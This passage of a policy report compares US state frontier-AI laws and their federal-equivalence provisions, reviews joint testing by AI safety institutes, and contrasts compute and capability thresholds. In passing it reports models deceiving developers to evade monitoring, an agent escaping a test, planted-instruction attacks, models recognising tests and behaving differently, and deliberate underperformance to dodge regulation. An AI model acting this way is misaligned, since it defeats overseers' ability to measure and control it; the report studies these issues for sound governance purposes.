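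The better reading is that a single federal document has to meet all the conditions, because each condition refers to "the law, regulation, or guidance document" in the singular. A developer might still argue that several documents could meet them together, since the agency may designate "one or more". A reporting rule from one federal agency and an audit rule from another would then be enough. The difference matters in practice because federal agencies often regulate one subject at a time.

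The audit condition is also stricter than the state's own audit rule. Under the enrolled text from the Illinois General Assembly, auditors check compliance with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and internal use, while incident reporting is in a different section. But a federal document must require audits of both risk assessment and "critical safety incident reporting". A federal law that copied the Illinois audit could therefore fail to meet the condition, unless the agency treated the difference as insubstantial.

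Illinois's reporting duty begins in January 2027 and its audit requirement a year later. During 2027, the state will be unable to recognise a federal reporting rule that does not require audits, even though it will not yet require them itself.

The Illinois legislature left the words "or stricter" out of the condition on catastrophic risk, though they appear in the conditions on reporting and audits. Read literally, the condition might not cover a federal ban on releasing dangerous models, because a ban would go well beyond anything in the state law. It's hard to believe legislators intended this, and the agency would probably treat a stricter federal rule as equivalent.

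### What "substantially" leaves to the agency

None of the three provisions defines "substantially equivalent" or explains how to compare rules that differ in several ways. Incident reporting alone has at least four parts: who must report, what counts as an incident, how soon the report is due and what it must contain. If a federal rule covers more incidents than the state rule but allows more time to report them, the state agency has to decide which difference matters more.

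The Food and Drug Administration faced a similar task in 1999, when it had a list of criteria for foreign inspectors but had not decided how to apply them. State agencies have a smaller job because they will compare written federal rules with their own rather than judge whole foreign systems. But three agencies could still reach three different conclusions about the same federal rule.

States can also change their own rules. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes RAISE Act 2.0, a bill that would require yearly outside audits in New York. The state's equivalence provision covers only incident reporting. Unless the bill extended it to audits, a developer could not count a federal audit it had passed toward New York's requirement.

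California's law includes a second, weaker link to federal rules, which is closer to harmonisation than recognition. When the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to definitions such as "frontier model", it must align them with federal definitions as far as the law's purposes allow.

### One direction only

The states can designate only federal documents. New York and Illinois have the same 72-hour deadline and almost the same definition of an incident, so they would be the easiest pair to match, but a report to one cannot replace a report to the other. New York's office may forward reports to other government bodies, possibly including those in Illinois, but the developer would still have to file its own report there. Under these provisions, meeting every state duty would not count toward federal compliance either.

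The shortcut in SB 315 does not cover European rules either, but a separate Illinois bill shows how a state could include them. Under that bill, a developer with a suitable safety protocol would satisfy one of its duties by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. The developer could also qualify through an agreement with a federal agency.

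No state appears to have designated a federal document. Of the three laws, only California's is already in force, and in May 2026 the state's reporting page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, listed no federal rule that developers could use instead. The New York and Illinois provisions take effect on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York has already opened its online portal for developers, but the portal is for state filings and doesn't create a federal alternative to them.

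### Four candidates

The states could apply the test to a few existing or proposed sets of rules, three of which are developed enough to compare part by part. The first is the federal framework for testing models before release, which began with an executive order of 2 June 2026. The second is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares with the state laws. The third is the EU's Code of Practice, which no state can designate but which is useful as a thought experiment.

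| Condition | June 2026 framework | Great American AI Act draft | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law, regulation or guidance | Uncertain | Yes, if Congress passes it | No |
| Incidents that developers must report | None published | Some without actual harm, but not deception | Serious incidents, including cyberattacks with small losses |
| Deadline | None published | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
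| Aim of reducing catastrophic risk | Partly, through security testing | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | None published | Every six months | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| Likely result | Fails in all three states | Passes in California, fails in New York and Illinois | Fails in all three, even if it were federal |

The June framework involves testing models for risks to national security and cybersecurity. This is a different activity from reporting incidents, so the framework fails the first condition in every state. It might still do more for safety than an incident report, because the government can find a danger before anyone is hurt, but the state test does not take this into account.

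The framework's secrecy is a further obstacle. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about it. A state agency cannot compare its own law with criteria it has not seen, and a developer cannot safely promise to meet them. States would need a published document to designate even if, as Lawfare argued in October, the supposedly voluntary scheme had become a licensing system in practice.

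A state would first have to decide whether the White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is a "law, regulation, or guidance document" before comparing its substance. A political accord is not obviously any of these, though a federal agency could restate its terms as guidance. The guidance would need to define a reportable incident and set a reporting deadline, because a state could not compare a general promise to share information about risks with a deadline of 15 days or 72 hours. For Illinois, the guidance would also have to require independent audits.

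Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the **Great American AI Act** in mid-2026. It borrows much of its structure from the state laws, including the compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers would report incidents to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The draft's definition of an incident is wider than the states' in one way, because it doesn't require anyone to have been harmed. An agent that escaped from a test and broke into a logistics firm, as in the earlier example, might therefore be reportable. But the definition leaves out models that deceive their developers to get round monitoring. If the deception caused no other incident, the developer wouldn't have to report it under the draft, but would in California if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

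The draft would also exempt developers with revenue of $50 million or less. A start-up with revenue of $30 million that trained a large enough model would have to report incidents to the states but would have no federal reporting duty. If a state designated the draft without dealing with this, the start-up might claim that it complied with state law without reporting anything. The state could prevent this by requiring any developer that relies on the federal standard to report, whatever its size.

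California would probably still find the draft equivalent, since the two deadlines match and the wider definition makes up for some of what is missing. New York would have a harder time doing so, because fifteen days is five times as long as 72 hours, and a fast-moving cyberattack could do most of its damage by then. New York would get a copy of the federal report, but only when the developer sent it to the federal government.

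Illinois has the same 72-hour deadline, so the draft would probably fail there too, even though its audit requirements are stricter. The draft would require large developers to hire a licensed auditor every six months to judge whether their safeguards were adequate and whether they had complied. Illinois requires only a yearly audit of compliance and does not license auditors. But a federal document must meet every condition, so the stricter audits cannot make up for the slower reports.

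If a federal agency reissued the EU Code's provisions as guidance, that would solve the problem of form. The Code's four reporting deadlines, the longest of which is 15 days, would all meet California's normal deadline. But even the shortest, two days, is too slow for California's 24-hour rule on imminent danger. In New York and Illinois, only the two-day deadline would be fast enough for an ordinary report.

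The Code's definition of an incident is wider on cyberattacks but probably doesn't cover deception that hasn't yet caused harm. The Code requires more than the states do on risk but would still fail the Illinois audit condition, because its outside experts evaluate models and don't audit the developer's compliance.

California could fairly easily address its main objection by accepting the Code's reports while keeping its own 24-hour rule. The current law does not clearly allow Cal OES to designate part of a document and add a condition, although the words "to the extent that" might be read to permit it.

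### Whether Congress should override the states

Under the US Constitution, Congress can displace state laws, which is called preemption. A developer would then follow one federal rule whether or not any state considered it equivalent. The Great American AI Act would preempt state laws for three years by barring states from enforcing those that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most.

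The draft is the strongest federal candidate for recognition, but if Congress passed it as written, there might be no state duties left for it to satisfy. State agencies would have reason to apply their test only after the three-year ban ended, and only if the federal duties were still in force. The ban's scope is also uncertain, because the draft would leave states free to regulate how companies offer and use AI after release, but many laws cover both those subjects and development.

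Supporters of preemption can point to the table's results. If California accepted the federal rule and the other two states rejected it, a developer would still have to report one incident under three different systems. Any state could also change its requirements later and withdraw its recognition. The three states' laws also affect people in other states, who can't vote for those legislators. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because frontier developers operate nationwide.

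That observation also weakens the case for preemption. If three states with very similar laws have already produced something close to a national standard, developers face less variation than the word "patchwork" suggests. Some differences remain, such as reporting deadlines of 72 hours and 15 days, but a company can deal with this one by reporting to everyone within 72 hours.

The states' approach also avoids a gap in protection, because state duties stay in force until a state agency has judged a federal replacement good enough. In 2025 Congress considered the opposite, a ten-year pause on state AI regulation in a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The Daily Herald reported that when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to.

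On the evidence so far, the states have the better argument about timing, because no comprehensive federal law has replaced their duties. Their argument about uniformity is weaker, because even an excellent federal law could satisfy only the reporting duties in California and New York, and developers would still have to meet those states' other requirements separately. Congress could address both concerns by displacing a state duty only where a federal duty at least as strict is already in force. Someone would still have to compare the duties, but one federal body or court could do so for every state.

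Recognition could also affect court rulings if Congress does not say whether a federal law overrides state laws. A court can still find that it does so by implication, for example because a company cannot obey both. Morrison Foerster argues that the states' recognition provisions make such a ruling less likely, since a developer could satisfy the state by following the federal rule. This defence works best if state agencies designate federal rules. If New York refused to recognise a federal reporting law, a developer would have to meet both sets of requirements, and the provision would do little to help the state in court. It would not help at all against an express ban like the one in the draft.

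Wilson Sonsini considers Illinois more exposed to a federal challenge than the other states because it requires yearly audits. Illinois's equivalence provision gives it less protection than the other states' provisions give them, because a federal law without audits could not qualify as substantially equivalent.

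## Whether regulators can rely on each other's test results

A state agency can compare two reporting deadlines by reading the statutes. To compare limits on what a model can do, regulators must also compare the tests used to measure it. A limit of 80% on an exam means little if each country gives the exam differently.

### One model, three laboratories

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone could download. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the tests, which were a pilot for the new network. The institutes wanted to study their own methods rather than the model, so they used public tests on which they thought leading models already scored near the maximum.

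One test, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. Each institute showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples. The results still differed, with the American institute measuring 96.4%, the British one 94.8% and the Singaporean one 89.9%.

The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that their software extracted the final answers differently and that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. If a rule had set a threshold of 90%, this change would have moved the model from below it to above it.

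The institutes also ran SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. This time they deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much the prompts affected the results.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

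There was no error to correct here, so the three scores remained different. Suppose the test had measured a dangerous ability, and a law had required safeguards for any model that scored 80 or more. Only the American institute would have required safeguards. Adding more test questions wouldn't have resolved the disagreement, because the gap between the American and British scores was more than 20 times either institute's margin of error.

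For a dangerous ability, the American score is the better guide, because a determined attacker would also prepare prompts carefully. The British score might better reflect how the model performs for people who type simple requests.

If the other two institutes had accepted the British result instead of running their own tests, none of them would have known that the model could reach 82.7. A high score shows that a model can do something, as long as it didn't cheat, but a low score may only show that the testers didn't try hard enough. Regulators can therefore more readily accept a foreign test that finds a model dangerous than one that finds it safe. Developers usually want their models to be found safe, so they have a reason to choose the laboratory that puts the least effort into testing.

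### Later joint exercises

The network has since run two larger exercises. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the one that ended in early 2025, in which nine members tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages. Another AI model marked the answers, and people then checked its marks.

The results differed greatly depending on whether people or an AI judge marked the answers. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, people judged 81 unacceptable, and the AI judge caught 41 of these. Under a rule allowing at most 15% unacceptable answers, the model would have passed based on the AI judge's marks (about 10% unacceptable) but failed based on the human marks (about 20%). Across the languages, the AI judge most often disagreed with people when a model gave a warning and then provided the harmful information.

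Human markers also disagreed with one another. When a model explained how someone might disable copyright enforcement, its French and English answers were similar, but only the French marker thought the answer gave enough detail to act on. Another request, about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, was meant to be improper, but the Canadian team pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was legal there.

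Results in one language were also a poor guide to results in another. In Japan's tests, attempts to trick one model with planted instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. A Japanese regulator that relied on the English result would have greatly underestimated how often the attempts succeeded in Japanese.

In July 2025 the network published an exercise on agents, which are models that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two AI judges disagreed with human markers in roughly 23% and 28% of cases about whether an agent had behaved safely. Agents are harder to mark than chatbots because an agent can begin a harmful task, stop halfway and ask for clarification. Human markers counted this as a failure, but some AI judges passed it.

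The exercise also included 119 hacking tasks, which the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran on two models. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that all three began with the same settings and then varied them one at a time. Most changes, such as rewording the prompt or removing one tool, made little difference. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes.

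This suggests that laboratories may not have to match every detail for regulators to accept each other's results. But Seah and colleagues warn that this finding may not hold for more capable models. In the simulated attack on a company's network discussed earlier, performance kept improving well beyond 10 million tokens, so a token limit that is high enough for one generation of models can be too low for the next.

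Faults in the test also lowered some scores. A keyword search found signs of technical problems in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one task gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A foreign regulator that saw only the final score would have taken those failures as evidence that the model was bad at hacking.

### What the network has agreed

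The network has ten members, including the EU and the United States but not China. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, as announced in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the members published in February 2026. Evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they start, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They should also check the quality of their results, estimate uncertainty and consider different languages and cultures. Finally, they should estimate performance realistically, report on each evaluation separately and present findings that non-specialists can understand.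 NIST, the American standards agency, was more cautious, calling the consensus "preliminary" in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

These principles would help regulators find out why two results differ, but wouldn't make them agree. For example, they allow evaluators to measure either a model's best performance or its performance in expected use, depending on the purpose. The American and British institutes could have followed all eight principles in 2024 and still reported 82.7 and 73.3.

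The members also left five questions open:

- whether evaluations should start from a theory of how a model could cause harm
- what to prioritise when time and money are short
- what information to share
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test a whole AI system, including its tools, rather than the model alone

According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the French institute recommends starting with light tests and running deeper ones if those find something. This is a sensible use of a small budget, but a foreign regulator would need to know which kind of test produced a reassuring result.

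In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first detailed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It covers tests that software can mark, mostly tests of ability. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and the particular problems of testing agents, though the members plan to work on agents next. It also leaves out how to interpret results, which is what a regulator most needs to know when deciding whether a score from a foreign test meets its own limit.

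### What has to be fixed before a result carries over

A regulator that receives a foreign test result needs to know the conditions behind it. At least eight matter.

| Condition | What the laboratory should state | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, and which company ran it | People use a version that nobody tested |
| Elicitation | The prompts and settings it tried, and the effort it spent | A weak attempt makes the model look weak |
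| Tools | What the model could use, and whether it worked | A software fault looks like a lack of ability |
| Attempts | The number per task, and how it combined them | The same attempts produce different scores |
| Scoring | The marking rules, the judge and any human checks | A lenient judge hides failures |
| Statistical error | The number of questions and the likely range | Chance decides which side of the limit a model falls on |
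| Safeguards | Whether they were on or off | A regulator mistakes a refusal for an inability |
| Expiry | A date, and any events that end the result's validity sooner | An old result covers a model that can now do more |

Laboratories should use identical scoring rules, but identical prompts can be a mistake when the aim is to find out what a model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly on another. The network's guidance therefore allows prompts to vary in these tests. Regulators could instead agree on a minimum effort, such as how many tokens testers must allow and which techniques they must try.

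How a laboratory combines the results of repeated attempts can matter as much as the number of attempts. In the agent exercise, one model had mixed results on 57% of the tasks in one set, succeeding on some attempts and failing on others. Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts on every task. Its average score is 30%, but it scores 100% if one success per task is enough. The 100% figure may be more relevant if a single successful attack could do serious damage, especially if an attacker can keep trying.

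ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's AI safety institute, illustrates statistical error with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The model's score on similar questions probably lies between 74% and 89%, so the result can't show whether it is above a limit of 80%. By the same method, a laboratory would need about 700 questions to show that a model scoring 83% is above that limit.

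Good elicitation requires setting aside some of those questions for tuning prompts. If testers tune their prompts on the questions used for the final score, the prompts may work only on those questions. The network's guidance suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final score. With a 100-question test, that could leave only 30 for the final score. A model that answered 25 of them correctly would also score 83%, but the likely range would be 66% to 93%. Regulators therefore need much larger tests than they might expect.

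A model can be tested with its safeguards on or off, depending on what the regulator wants to know. A test with safeguards on shows what an ordinary user can get from the model, while a test with them off shows what someone could do after stealing the weights or finding a way around the refusals. A regulator that needs one kind of result can't rely on a foreign test of the other kind.

Test results need an expiry date because they can become outdated even if the model stays the same, as testers find better prompts and developers connect the model to new tools. A reassuring result may also not hold for newer models. In the agent exercise, the Canadian team found that agents often started harmful tasks in Farsi but failed to finish them because they handled the translated tools badly. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. Regulators could let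 a result lapse after a fixed number of months, or sooner if the developer changes the model, its tools or its safeguards.

### Accrediting laboratories

In most other fields, regulators rely on accreditation instead of checking all of this for every foreign test. Accreditation means that an independent body has inspected a laboratory and confirmed that it can carry out particular tests competently.

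ISO/IEC 17025, the usual standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory to be impartial, employ competent staff, use valid methods and evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements. The laboratory must also compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can. When it declares a pass or fail, it needs a rule that takes measurement error into account.

The accreditation bodies also check one another, under an arrangement set up by ILAC, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation. A Canadian regulator can trust a test report from a Japanese laboratory because a Japanese body has accredited the laboratory and foreign experts have examined that body. The arrangement gives the regulator a good reason to accept the report but doesn't oblige it to.

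An accreditor could already check an AI testing laboratory's staff, record-keeping and independence. It would be much harder to check whether the laboratory's measurements are right. A laboratory that weighs things can compare its scales with reference weights that have been checked against a national standard, but there is no such standard for a model's hacking ability.

Reference models could fill part of this gap. An organiser would send every laboratory the same downloadable model and compare their scores, much as the three institutes did in 2024. A laboratory that scored nearly ten points below the best one would learn that its elicitation was weak. The organiser could also include a model with a hidden ability known only to the organiser, and see which laboratories found it.

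Accreditation would have to be narrow and frequently renewed. A laboratory that runs multiple-choice tests well may not be able to test agents, so it should need separate approval for each. The five or six years between audits under the EU–US medicines agreement would be far too long for AI. A new comparison each year, or with each major generation of models, would be more suitable.

Accreditation would also need to protect laboratories' independence, because a laboratory may depend on developers for fees and access to models. ISED recommends that evaluators disclose such relationships, which can help a foreign regulator judge the risk of bias. An accreditor could go further and refuse to approve a laboratory that depends too heavily on one developer.

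Many countries would have little to offer such a system at first. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification. These countries would gain the most from using foreign laboratories but would also find it hardest to notice if one did poor work.

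### Tests that others cannot repeat

Regulators can't publish every test. Questions about biological weapons may contain dangerous information, and a list of ways to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. Even harmless questions lose their value if they end up in a model's training data, because the model may then reproduce memorized answers.

ISED suggests giving different audiences different amounts of detail. The public would get a general description, while trusted governments could see more under suitable controls. Developers might need a full account of the weaknesses to fix them.

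*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that companies need to keep their models private and outside testers need to keep their tests private, and that current methods are particularly bad at protecting the tests. A developer that sees the questions while a laboratory runs them could train its next model to pass.

Results from classified tests are the hardest for other regulators to recognise. AISI points out that state evaluators can use their national security expertise to assess a model. This can make a test more realistic, but it also means most foreign regulators can never repeat it.

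Suppose the British institute tells the EU's AI Office that a model gave no serious help on a classified biology test. The Office can't see the questions, but it could ask how many there were, how experts checked them and how hard the testers tried to elicit the model's abilities. It could also ask how several older models scored on the same test. If its own tests ranked those models in the same order, it would have some reason to trust the British result. It still wouldn't know whether the institute meant the same thing by "no serious help" as it did.

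The two governments would also need the legal power to exchange company secrets, the lack of which helped to delay the medicines agreement.

Regulators can now learn less from test records than they used to, even when the records are complete. In December 2026, AISI reported that recent models are harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve difficult problems without writing out their reasoning. In the 2025 exercise, testers could tell that some agents had recognised the simulation because the agents wrote about it. One agent invented personal details for a false application and described the task as an exercise. A newer model might recognise a simulation without leaving any sign of this in the records.

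The network's guidance warns that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and that it may recognise one without saying so. This limits what regulators can learn by comparing results from different laboratories. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, every laboratory may report the same falsely reassuring result.

### The EU's AI Office and the British institute

In March 2025, Lara Thurnherr, Risto Uuk and colleagues suggested in *Looking ahead* that the EU's AI Office and the British institute could recognise each other's evaluation results. They also proposed joint tests of models after release, a clear division of who tests which systems, and consistent ways to accredit the people who develop tests. A memorandum of understanding between the two bodies could be a first step.

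They would keep tests that use sensitive information or need deep access to a model within one institution, because each extra recipient could leak secrets. When a method is uncertain, they suggest that both institutions interpret the results independently. The 2024 reading test supports this advice, since the institutes learned how much prompts mattered only because all three had done the work.

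When Thurnherr and colleagues wrote, the AI Office had not yet carried out technical evaluations, but it did so within months. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the Office was one of the three members that ran the hacking tests on agents. The two institutions have therefore already used the same tests with the same starting settings, which is a much better basis for recognition than a general promise to cooperate.

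Their different powers are a bigger obstacle. The AI Office enforces a law, while the British institute depends on developers' cooperation. A developer might be less willing to submit a model to the institute if a bad result could lead to an EU fine, and Anthropic has already declined to submit one once. If the institute sent the Office only favourable results, companies would keep cooperating, but the results would mislead the Office.

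The Office could start with released models and tests that both institutions can see in full. It could treat a British finding of dangerous ability as grounds for an immediate investigation. It should accept a finding of safety only if the British testers met an agreed minimum standard for elicitation and the result has not expired. For classified tests, it would also need its own evidence, at least until the two institutions have compared their results on several models.

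## Where a common line could be drawn: compute, capability or risk

Even if two laboratories measured a model the same way, their governments would have to agree on which quantity to limit and at what level. Laws on frontier AI mostly base their thresholds on training compute, while developers mostly base theirs on capability. Some older industries limit risk itself by setting a maximum probability for a given amount of harm.

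### Training compute

A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. Llama 3.1 405B, which three national institutes tested in 2024, has about 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's trigger of 10²⁵ and below the American states' trigger of 10²⁶.

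A developer chooses both numbers before training starts, so a regulator can learn months in advance which models it will have to examine. It can also check the total later against records of which chips ran and for how long. Two regulators using the same threshold would therefore usually agree on which models it covers, as long as they count the same computing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports disagreement over whether to count the computing that developers do after initial training, or that a model uses when people run it.

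A compute threshold is easy to state but can be hard to agree on. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would start regulating models at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

By the estimates given earlier, the European trigger covered about 18 models in May 2026 and the American one covered 3. But any fixed figure becomes a worse guide to danger as algorithms improve. If the compute needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 1.1×10²⁵ in two years and 3.7×10²⁴ in three. By the third year, it would fall below both triggers while being just as good at hacking as today's model.

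Developers are also spending more on training, so a fixed compute threshold covers more and more models that are no longer unusual. A regulator has to lower the threshold to keep covering models with the same dangerous ability, but raise it to cover only the leading models.

A training-compute threshold also doesn't count compute spent after training. In the simulated attack on a company's network, a larger token limit improved performance without changing the training total. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's answers and gives it some of the large model's ability with much less compute. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI is seeing more attempts to distill its models.

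The EU can update its figure more easily than California can. The AI Act lets the European Commission amend the EU's trigger, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change the state's. Scholefield and colleagues cite some researchers who want a review every couple of months and others who want a yearly meeting of governments. If two regulators agreed on a figure and only one could change it quickly, their triggers would soon differ again.

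Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested using technical benchmarks instead to decide which companies an American standards body should govern, according to thezvi's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. Benchmarks would track ability more closely than compute does. But nobody knows a model's score before the model exists, and a developer could make its model do badly on the test to avoid regulation.

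Koessler and colleagues advise against using compute to decide whether a developer may go ahead with something risky. For mutual recognition, compute is a good way to agree on which models to examine first, but it isn't a good basis for accepting that a model is safe. If a developer shows that its model used only 9×10²⁴ FLOP, a foreign regulator learns something about the developer's budget but very little about what the model can do.

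### Capability thresholds at three developers

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs safeguards. It is a better guide to danger than compute because it applies regardless of how the developer trained the model, and testers can look for the ability before anyone is hurt.

Three frameworks show how hard it is to find common wording: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025); and the April 2026 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as described in *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026).

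| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Model can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors | Model helps attackers with low to medium resources cause severe harm |
| Novel biological or chemical weapons | Model can replace scarce human expertise | Critical: model can "enable an expert", or do the whole job itself | No separate level |
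| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High and Critical levels | Model helps with high-impact attacks at severe scale |
| AI research | Model replaces all research staff, or progress doubles in speed | High: a skilled assistant for every researcher. Critical: a fivefold speed-up, or a superhuman researcher | Model automates any research team, or progress accelerates substantially |
| Loss of control | Depends on the model's access and ability to deceive, and on how far people rely on it | Under research, no threshold | An early-warning level for stealth and awareness of its situation |

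For biological weapons, OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate science or engineering degree. A regulator might reasonably take "novice" to mean someone with no scientific training, which would set the threshold much higher because a model has to be far more capable to guide such a person through laboratory work. Google DeepMind's level is based on an attacker's resources rather than skill, so a well-funded group of amateurs would count as novices under OpenAI's definition but might fall outside Google DeepMind's wording.

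The frameworks also differ on what the model must help with. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it can help a novice create a known threat, while Anthropic's threshold also requires help with deploying the weapon. A model that could help a biology graduate grow a pathogen but not spread it would meet OpenAI's threshold and probably not Anthropic's.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all measure how much help a model gives relative to a baseline, but they do not always use the same baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares it with the best AI models of 2023. Chatbots could already explain a good deal of biology by 2023, so a new model adds less relative to a 2023 baseline than to a 2021 one.

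At the higher level, the word "expert" also means different things. In OpenAI's threshold, the model helps an expert develop a new kind of threat. In Anthropic's, the model replaces the expert, one of the world's few leading specialists, whom a well-resourced team would otherwise recruit. The team might have millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from top universities.

Neither "meaningful" nor "significantly" has a numerical definition, and developers don't always wait until they are sure a threshold has been crossed before they act. According to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. A company that acts when it can't rule out a danger is stricter than one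 that waits for proof, even if their thresholds are worded identically.

The scale of harm differs too. OpenAI's framework concerns the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chemical attack that killed 200 people would be large enough for the American states' definition of catastrophic risk but far too small for OpenAI's framework.

OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks covers models that automate either whole attacks or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model is Critical if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction.

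On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a hardened web browser and taken full control of a hardened operating system. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws during a benchmark test. This is impressive evidence of ability, but the published examples cover few systems, and the threshold refers to "many". OpenAI judged the evidence sufficient, but a regulator that wanted successes against ten different systems might have disagreed without misreading the threshold.

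**AI research.** The three developers worry that models could speed up AI development so much that people can't keep up with the dangers. If automated research tripled the pace of progress, it would meet Anthropic's threshold, which requires a doubling, but not the speed test in OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A model that could do the researchers' work at three times the price would meet Anthropic's threshold, which allows up to five times, but probably not Google DeepMind's, which requires approximately comparable costs.

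**Loss of control.** Anthropic's threshold depends partly on where people use the model. It applies when a model has extensive access to sensitive assets, people rely on it heavily, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. A foreign laboratory could test the model's ability to deceive, but that test wouldn't show whether the model was running the developer's security systems. OpenAI treats a model's ability to copy itself and survive without people as a subject for research, because it doesn't think its account of the danger is developed enough to set a threshold.

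The EU's Code of Practice does not settle these differences, because it requires developers to define their own "risk tiers" for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and refer to capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. Developers may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. Two developers can therefore follow the Code with tiers at different levels. METR (2025) has published a sample framework, based mainly on the Code, that includes a section on risk tiers, but METR does not believe the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels. The AI Office receives every signatory's full framework, so it is well placed to compare the tiers and propose a common one.

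The wording also changes often. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" weapons development by state programmes with moderate resources. The 2026 policy refers to a well-resourced team instead. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. OpenAI is rewriting its framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. If an agreement between regulators referred to "Anthropic's biological threshold", Anthropic could change the agreement by editing its policy.

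A developer can also keep a threshold but change what follows from it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic first promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Its current policy separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused, less careful ones could set the pace. This is an argument for common thresholds with common duties, and Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence.

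### Red lines

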